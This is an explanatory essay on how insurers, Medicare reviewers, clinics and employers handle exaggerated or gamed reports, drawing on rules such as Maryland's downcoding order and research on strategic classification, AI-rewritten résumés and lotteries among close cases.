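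Maryland has ruled that insurers must ask for evidence before paying less. In March 2026, Cigna agreed to pay the state an $80,000 penalty and stop automatically cutting payments there, according to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *MIA v. Cigna Health & Life Insurance Company* (2026). The regulator's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) explains that an insurer may dispute a claim and request the records, but may not lower the code on its own assessment. If an audit shows a pattern of improper coding by a doctor, the insurer can require records with every claim from that doctor. The American Medical Association had similarly proposed limiting requests for records to doctors whose coding differs greatly from their peers'. Cigna says its policy promotes accurate payment and that it will continue limited reviews in line with Maryland law, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Maryland orders Cigna to halt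 underpaying doctors or give cause*.

Two other states have chosen different safeguards. A 2026 Indiana law requires insurers to notify doctors of each cut, bans cuts based only on AI or only on a diagnosis, and lets doctors group their appeals, according to the American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2026). From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act* will let software flag a claim but require a person to make or review the decision. That person must consider the information on the claim, but the Act requires a review of medical records only if the doctor disputes the cut, so the reviewer may at first have no more information than the software had.

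### Review before treatment in Medicare

Prior authorisation lets an insurer refuse to cover a treatment before it happens. In WISeR, the Medicare pilot that began in January 2026, the companies that review requests earn a share of the savings from refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a refusal counts towards those savings only if the request failed Medicare's criteria and nobody has overturned the decision. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company pays for each new review.

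These safeguards weaken the incentive to refuse but don't remove it. Suppose a refusal that stands earns $100, and doctors overturn half of all wrongful refusals. A wrongful refusal then still earns $50 on average, before the cost of further reviews, while an approval earns nothing. Companies with low quality scores lose only 5 to 10% of their payments, according to records the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing CMS. A cut of that size on all its payments could still matter to a company with many legitimate refusals, and CMS can also remove a company from the pilot.

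EFF, which campaigns against the programme's lack of transparency, found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS chose the procedures because it thought they were prone to waste or fraud, so a high refusal rate doesn't prove the decisions were wrong. The evidence of delay is clearer. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to reply within three. Hanson reports that in a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete took four to eight weeks just to get approved. Some of the companies blamed a rushed start.

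According to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026), the pilot now also lets providers skip the process for a year if at least 80% of their requests were approved. This spares reliable doctors the paperwork, provided the earlier decisions were sound.

Congress could still end the pilot. The House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on funding it, but the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead leaves it running until at least 11 December 2026.

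### Appeals that anyone can write

A language model can draft an appeal in minutes, which helps patients who would otherwise give up. A letter to CMS from the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), a critic of WISeR, cites a federal inspector's finding that private Medicare plans overturned 75% of appealed refusals. But the inspector's 2018 report found that people appealed only about 1% of refusals. They may have picked the strongest cases, so the 75% rate doesn't apply to refusals in general.

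Independent reviewers in New York also overturned insurers' denials in 46.7% of the 51,394 cases they closed between 2019 and 2025, according to ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts*. Those figures cover appeals of every kind, so they don't show whether letters written with AI do better.

If AI makes appealing easier, success rates may fall even as more patients get the right decision. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 200 of 1,000 requests. Without AI, patients appeal 20 refusals and win 15. With AI, they appeal 300 and win 120. The success rate falls from 75% to 40%, but eight times as many wrongful refusals are corrected. The insurer would be wrong to take the lower rate as a sign of frivolous appeals and give each letter less attention. An appeal also differs from a cover letter because it includes medical records, which can still be persuasive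 when fluent writing no longer is.

### Photographs as evidence

Car and home insurers often ask for photographs of the damage. Photographs used to be hard for most people to fake, so insurers could treat them almost as an independent check. But a photograph that the claimant takes and sends is a self-report, and AI image tools have made it much easier to alter or fake.

There is little independent evidence of how often this happens. In 2024, the insurer Allianz said cases involving altered images, videos or documents in Britain had risen by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Allianz has an interest in deterring fraud, and a 300% rise could still mean few cases if the starting number was small. Most of the edits it described were simple and needed no advanced AI.

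There is better evidence that people are poor at spotting fakes. The psychologists Sophie Nightingale, Kimberley Wade and Derrick Watson tested this in 2017 with ordinary photographs, some of them edited. Participants did only a little better than chance, and often couldn't locate the change even when they suspected one. The images predate today's AI tools, which can leave fewer visible clues. An insurer would gain more from evidence the claimant doesn't control, such as a garage's inspection, than from having staff study the picture more closely. It could keep inspections for large or doubtful claims, since inspecting every cracked phone would cost more than the fraud.

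### How British law treats false answers

An insurer can also penalise falsehoods it can prove. Under Britain's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, consumers applying for a policy must take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts, but they don't have to volunteer anything the insurer hasn't asked about. Whether they took reasonable care depends partly on how clear and specific the questions were, so an insurer that asks vague questions bears some of the risk.

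The insurer has a remedy only if the consumer failed to take reasonable care and the insurer can show that it would have refused cover or offered different terms had it known the truth. The remedy depends on the kind of misstatement.

| What the consumer did | What the insurer may do |
|---|---|
| Took reasonable care but got something wrong | Nothing, so it must pay valid claims in full |
| Was careless, and would have paid a higher premium | Reduce the payout in proportion |
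| Was careless, and would have had other terms, such as an exclusion | Apply those terms |
| Was careless, and would not have got a policy | Refuse all claims but return the premiums |
| Was deliberate or reckless | Refuse all claims and usually keep the premiums |

For a higher premium, the calculation is

payout = valid claim × premium paid ÷ premium the insurer would have charged.

If a driver carelessly forgets to mention a speeding conviction and pays a premium of £400 instead of £500, the insurer pays £8,000 on a valid claim for £10,000. To treat the answer as deliberate or reckless, the insurer has to prove that the driver knew it was untrue or misleading, or didn't care whether it was, and also knew that the matter was relevant to the insurer, or didn't care whether it was. The law presumes that the driver knew the matter was relevant if the insurer asked a clear and specific question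 about it.

The Insurance Act 2015 covers lies about the claim itself and is harsher. If someone dishonestly exaggerates a loss, the insurer can refuse the whole claim, including the genuine part, and end the policy. The UK Supreme Court softened this in 2016 by holding that a lie does not forfeit a valid claim if it turns out to make no difference to what the insurer owes. A driver who edits a photograph to make a real dent more visible might therefore still get paid, while one who adds a second dent and claims for both could get nothing for either.

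### Penalties compared with discounts

Suppose 1,000 policyholders each lose £1,000, and 100 of them claim £1,500. An insurer that wanted to pay the correct total could cut every claim by about 4.8%. The 900 honest claimants would each receive £952, and the 100 who exaggerated would each receive £1,429. Honest claimants would bear the cost of the exaggeration, and those who exaggerated would keep most of their gain.

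If the insurer instead investigates some claims and removes only the proven exaggeration, honest claimants get their full £1,000. But exaggerating still carries no risk, since anyone caught also gets £1,000. It becomes risky if anyone caught forfeits the whole claim. If the insurer investigates a fraction *q* of claims and always finds the truth, an exaggerated claim then pays (1 − *q*) × £1,500 on average, which is less than £1,000 once *q* is above one third.

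Checking a third of all claims would be expensive, and the threat of losing everything is fair only if insurers rarely mistake errors for lies. A British insurer has to prove dishonesty before it can refuse the genuine part of a claim, whereas Dutch parents could lose a year's childcare benefit over a missing document. When insurers must prove dishonesty, penalising it is fairer than discounting everyone's claims, because an honest person can avoid the penalty by telling the truth.

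Insurers usually risk much less than policyholders when they are wrong. A policyholder who exaggerates can lose the genuine part of a claim, but an insurer that wrongly lowers a doctor's billing code may only have to pay the difference, and only if the doctor appeals. If the insurer also had to cover the cost of each successful appeal, it would have less reason to make cuts it couldn't justify.

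## Who bears the cost when every report is discounted

If an insurer cuts every claim by the same percentage, each honest claimant loses the same share. Most discounts fall less evenly, because people can exaggerate to make up for them, and some find that harder than others or refuse to do it. The advice to expect exaggeration and the advice to believe people conflict most directly here.

### Why accuracy and burden can rise together

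*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) introduced social burden, the average cost of being accepted for people who should be. It counts the lowest cost of any change that would get each person accepted, even if that person would decide the change wasn't worth making, so it doesn't depend on how people actually behave.

Suppose a clinic has equal numbers of patients with true severities of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and only the 7s and 8s are urgent. As before, a patient gains 1 from an appointment and loses 0.5 for each point of exaggeration, so patients will exaggerate by up to two points.

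| Cut-off | Patients the clinic sees | Wrong decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5s and above | 50% | 0 |
| 8 | 6s and above | 25% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 7s and above | None | 0.75 |

At a cut-off of 9, getting in puts a burden of 1 on a patient with a true 7 and 0.5 on a patient with a true 8. Milli and colleagues prove that the same trade-off holds whenever the burden grows as people try to look more deserving, and looking less deserving carries no burden. Under that assumption, every rule works like a cut-off on the chance that a person deserves a yes. A gatekeeper that starts from the rule that would be best without gaming can become more accurate only by raising the cut-off, which also raises the burden.

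A gatekeeper can discount reports only in part, as the clinic would with a cut-off of 8. Milli and colleagues recommend this for disaster relief, where victims may find it very hard to change their records but false claims use up scarce supplies.

They also examined 301,536 American credit scores and records of who later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. Among people who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. They therefore needed more extra points to reach any given cut-off, and raising the cut-off widened the gap in burden. The scores and repayments are real, but the researchers assumed a fixed cost for each extra point. Their result therefore shows which group a stricter lender would burden more, but doesn't measure what anyone spent on improving a score.

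In experiments reported in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), however, burden tended to be highest for models of middling accuracy and lower for the most accurate ones. Models with similar accuracy could also impose very different burdens. A designer choosing between models should therefore measure the burden each one imposes.

The clinic's cut-off of 9 also depends on the assumption that everyone games perfectly. If they did, people just short of a cut-off would move exactly to it, leaving a visible gap below. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that real data often look smoother. Many American lenders required a credit score of 620 for their best loans, but scores from 2003 show no jump there. Exam scores in New York did jump at the pass mark, because teachers were adjusting them, until grading reforms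 in 2012 largely stopped this. If people are slightly wrong about where the cut-off is, the best cut-off is lower than the standard theory recommends, which makes the burden smaller.

### When gaming costs some people more

Now suppose that some of the clinic's patients find it twice as hard to exaggerate, perhaps because they speak little English or don't know which symptoms count. They will add only one point, so no single cut-off is right for both groups. A cut-off of 9 excludes patients in this group whose true score is 7, while a cut-off of 8 sorts this group correctly but admits patients from the other group whose true score is 6.

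*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that if a gatekeeper must treat two groups alike, any sensible cut-off can wrongly admit only people from the group that finds gaming easier and wrongly refuse only people from the group that finds it harder. This happens even when the gatekeeper knows how hard gaming is for everyone and tries to be as accurate as possible.

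Honest people are the extreme case of those who find gaming difficult, since they won't exaggerate whatever they stand to gain. A gatekeeper could in principle set a lower cut-off for patients who need an interpreter, but it can't do the same for honest patients because, unlike most disadvantaged groups, they are hard to identify.

*Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility* (Bong, 2026) shows that a gatekeeper has to trade off admitting people a programme would harm against refusing people it would help. For example, members of one group might be able to make their expected benefit look 0.90 higher than it is, while members of another can add only 0.35. To keep out everyone the programme would harm, the cut-off has to be 0.90, which also excludes members of the second group whom the programme would help by less than 0.55. A cut-off of 0.625 makes the largest possible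 error the same for both groups. It admits people in the first group whom the programme would harm by up to 0.275, and refuses people in the second whom it would help by less than 0.275.

Separate cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.35 would remove both errors. But the gatekeeper would have to know each person's group, and the law may forbid treating the groups differently.

### How a subsidy can leave people worse off

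Hu and colleagues show that helping people with high gaming costs, an obvious remedy if unequal costs cause the errors, can leave both the high-cost and low-cost groups worse off. In their example, applicants have scores between 0 and 1. Those with low gaming costs qualify with a true score of 0.4, and those with high costs qualify with 0.3.

Without a subsidy, the gatekeeper's best cut-off is about 0.398. It sorts the high-cost group perfectly but admits some unqualified people from the low-cost group. If the gatekeeper can subsidise the high-cost group, its best plan is to pay 44% of their gaming costs and raise the cut-off to 0.546. This removes the errors in the low-cost group, but the gatekeeper now refuses qualified high-cost applicants with true scores from 0.3 to 0.348.

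Even the high-cost applicants who still pass are worse off. For someone with a true score of 0.35, the cost of passing rises from 0.47 to 0.99 after the subsidy, and acceptance is worth only 1. Low-cost applicants also have further to go to pass, and they get no subsidy, which leaves the gatekeeper as the only one better off.

The harm comes from the higher cut-off, so Hu and colleagues advise gatekeepers who offer subsidies to keep their standard unchanged. The effect also depends on what the subsidy pays for. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) models a subsidy that lowers the cost of recourse (the steps a system recommends to people it has refused) but not the cost of manipulation. As the subsidy grows, both groups' costs and the gap between them fall towards zero. A benefits office following this logic would pay for a medical report or an interpreter, not for coaching in how to score higher.

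### Unequal AI tools

Some language models improve an application more than others. Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, had several models rewrite 50 qualified and 50 unqualified résumés, then scored them with an open-source screening tool. For a product manager job, the stronger models of the time, such as GPT-4o, raised the scores of the unqualified résumés to about the level of the qualified originals. Cheaper models made little difference on average. A second rewrite changed a résumé's score much less than the first.

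Cohen and colleagues use that last finding in their two-ticket scheme. The employer has its own model rewrite every résumé, scores both the submitted version and the new one, and keeps the higher score. An applicant who already used a good model gains little from the employer's rewrite, while one who had no help may gain a lot.

For an applicant whose original résumé falls below the cut-off,

chance of refusal = chance the applicant's rewrite fails × chance the employer's rewrite fails.

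Suppose a strong model gets a qualified applicant's résumé over the cut-off 60% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, a gap of 40 percentage points. If the employer's rewrite rescues half of the résumés that would otherwise fall short, the applicants' chances rise to 80% and 60%, and the gap halves to 20 points.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the scheme never widens the gap between qualified applicants with better and worse tools, and never lowers either group's chances. The proof rests on several assumptions:

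- Rewriting changes only the style of a résumé and leaves the facts alone.
- Both groups have the same mix of qualifications.
- The employer sets its cut-off high enough to accept no unqualified applicants.
- The same cut-off remains the best one after the employer starts rewriting.

The last assumption holds if the employer's model is no better than the best one applicants use, because the cut-off already keeps out unqualified people who used that model. A stronger model might lift some of these people over the cut-off, and the employer would then have to raise it.

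The employer can also repeat the rewriting many times. If its model is at least as good as the applicants' best, the gap shrinks towards zero as the number of rewrites grows. But repetition makes the third assumption more important, because an unqualified applicant with a 5% chance of passing on each attempt would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

In a test with 520 résumés from designers and project managers, half the applicants used GPT-4o and the rest had no AI. The two-ticket scheme cut the gap in acceptance rates between qualified applicants with and without GPT-4o from 27 percentage points to 1 for a design job, and from 10 to 5 for a project management job. When the second group used GPT-4o mini instead of no AI, the gap was already small. Even with the scheme, the screener still missed most qualified applicants, accepting only 38% of them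 for the design job and 14% for the project management job.

The scheme would not work for pain scores. It relies on a second rewrite adding little to a résumé that is already polished, but a clinic that added two points to every pain score would leave the patients in the same order. The clinic can't raise only the honest patients' scores, because it doesn't know which patients are honest.

More recent models still produce unequal results. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for the same candidates and nine models score them. Letters from two small models that people can run free on a laptop scored lowest. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger half of the candidates used one of these small models and the weaker half used a model whose letters scored highly. About two of the 25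 stronger candidates fell out of the top half because of the difference in tools, in addition to roughly two who would have fallen out through ordinary variation in scoring.

This may overstate the disadvantage of having little money, since many people without a subscription would use a free online chatbot instead. The researchers also paired CVs with jobs the candidates had never applied for. But every candidate had some AI help, so the study can't show how much worse people do without any. Letting the screener read the CV as well as the letter made the choice of writing model matter much less, and it is a simpler remedy than rewriting everything.

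Human readers may instead penalise AI writing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme that banned AI-written essays after ChatGPT's release. In 2025, a detector flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. In the previous two years, each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission, after adjusting for the rest of the application.

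Admissions staff did not use a detector, and their guesses were imperfect. In a separate exercise, the detector classed only about two-thirds of the essays they suspected as AI-written. Some of the penalty therefore probably falls on people who wrote their own essays. It also falls more often on international applicants, many of whom may have used AI to make up for a disadvantage in English.

### When people copy successful applicants

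One idea of fairness, called individual fairness, requires a gatekeeper to make similar decisions about similar people. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that this gives refused applicants a new way to game the rule, which is to find someone who was accepted and make their own application resemble that person's.

In simulations on seven datasets, rules designed for people who each game the system on their own typically lost 2 to 4% of their accuracy when people copied their peers. Lv and colleagues instead trained a rule on simulated copying, randomly varying whom each person could see. This made its decisions more accurate and consistent. They programmed the copying themselves, so the results don't show how often real applicants copy each other.

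In the model, people who can't see a successful applicant don't change their data. A first-generation university applicant might have no one to copy, while a classmate could copy an older sibling at the university. The fairness measure misses this disadvantage because it compares people after they have changed their data. If one of two identical applicants copies a successful friend, the two may no longer count as similar, and the rule can then accept one and refuse the other without appearing unfair.

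### Drawing lots among close cases

If a gatekeeper can't tell which borderline applicants are honest, it could give each of them a chance of being selected. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. If two patients need the same kidney and have survival chances of 51% and 49%, always choosing the first ignores the second patient's claim because of a two-point difference. Broome would hold a lottery that gives the patient with the stronger claim a better chance.

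A lottery looks much less fair if the survival chances are 99% and 1%. Jain and colleagues therefore suggest giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots only among those near the cut-off. They tested this on Swiss records of unemployed people, using a model to predict who would remain out of work for at least a year. There were enough places for a quarter of the people. Half the places went to those with the highest predicted risk, and a weighted lottery allocated the rest among those near the cut-off. The share of places going to people who did stay unemployed fell by only 0.8%.

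The loss was small partly because the model predicted poorly to begin with. Even without a lottery, only about 63% of the people it selected stayed unemployed. A gatekeeper with better information about borderline cases would lose more by ignoring it.

Lotteries also help when many gatekeepers use similar models. An applicant whom one employer's software underrates may get the same low score everywhere. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, a lottery that lowered each decision-maker's expected success by 2% cut the share of people whom everyone refused by more than 20%.

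A lottery changes the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it. If an appointment is worth 1 and people in the draw have a one-in-three chance, exaggerating to enter the draw is worth only a third. But someone already in it can gain two thirds by exaggerating enough to get a guaranteed place.

### Comparing the remedies

Raising a cut-off and giving reports less weight affect different people. In the earlier benefits agency example, the best weight on reports was 0.59. If the agency gave reports full weight, a claimant whose need is one unit above average but who is one unit worse than average at gaming would get only the average payment. With the lower weight, they get 0.24 more than that. A claimant with average need who is one unit better than average at gaming drops from 1 above the average payment to 0.35 above it. Under the lower weight, skilled gamers get less and people who game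 badly get more, whereas a higher cut-off rewards anyone able to clear it.

The lower weight also hurts people with the same high need and average gaming skill. Their payment falls from 1 above the average to 0.59 above it, and they cannot recover the difference if their need shows up only in what they say.

| Remedy | Who gains | Who loses | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cut-off | The gatekeeper, and deserving people who exaggerate | Deserving people who are honest or find gaming hard | Nearly everyone exaggerating by a similar amount |
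| Lower weight on reports | People who game badly, and people with other evidence | Skilled gamers, and people whose need shows only in their report | Other evidence that is harder to shape |
| Free help for everyone | People without good tools or advice | People who had an advantage, and possibly everyone if the standard rises | Help that adds little for those who already have it, and a fixed standard |
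| Checks near the cut-off | Honest people with borderline reports | Exaggerators, and people who are hard to check or can't wait | Affordable checks that find the truth |
| Lottery among close cases | Honest people who would otherwise just miss out | Some people who would otherwise just get in | Close cases that the gatekeeper really can't separate |

Of the five remedies, raising the cut-off is the hardest on honest people. Checking reports near the cut-off is the only remedy that directly separates honest reports from exaggerated ones, but it misses anyone who understates a serious problem and falls well below the range the gatekeeper checks.

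A gatekeeper that can't check every close case can check some and hold a lottery for the rest. Suppose the clinic with sixty patients has ten appointments left for the thirty people who report a 7 or an 8, and ten of those thirty are honest and urgent. A lottery alone would give appointments to about three of those ten. If clinicians examined twelve of the thirty at random, gave appointments to the urgent ones, and drew lots among the unexamined patients for the remaining places, about six of the ten would get appointments.

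### Data on people without skill or help

A gatekeeper needs to know how many people report honestly, and whether they differ from those who exaggerate. It could learn this by checking a random sample of all applicants, including people with low reports. A clinic might examine the people in its sample on the day they fill in the form, and record whether each had applied before, needed an interpreter or used an AI assistant. With 400 people in each of two groups, it could usually detect a difference if 40% exaggerated in one group and 50% in the other.

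If nearly everyone exaggerated by about the same amount, a higher cut-off would refuse few honest people. If first-time or unassisted applicants exaggerated much less than others, raising the cut-off would shift appointments away from them. If many people understated their symptoms, even checks near the cut-off would have to cover a wider range.

Gatekeepers also need to learn about the people they refuse. An employer could interview a random sample of applicants who scored just below its cut-off, then give them the same supervised test as those who scored just above. If applicants below the cut-off who wrote their applications without help did as well on the test as those above it who had help, the screener would be rewarding help with writing.

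To test free help, the employer could offer a random half of applicants a good AI model before they apply and give everyone the supervised test. It could then work out which of these applicants it would have accepted with a higher cut-off, with the two-ticket scheme and with a lottery. The comparison should include people who declined the help, because those who don't trust AI or don't know how to use it could still lose out when the tool is free.
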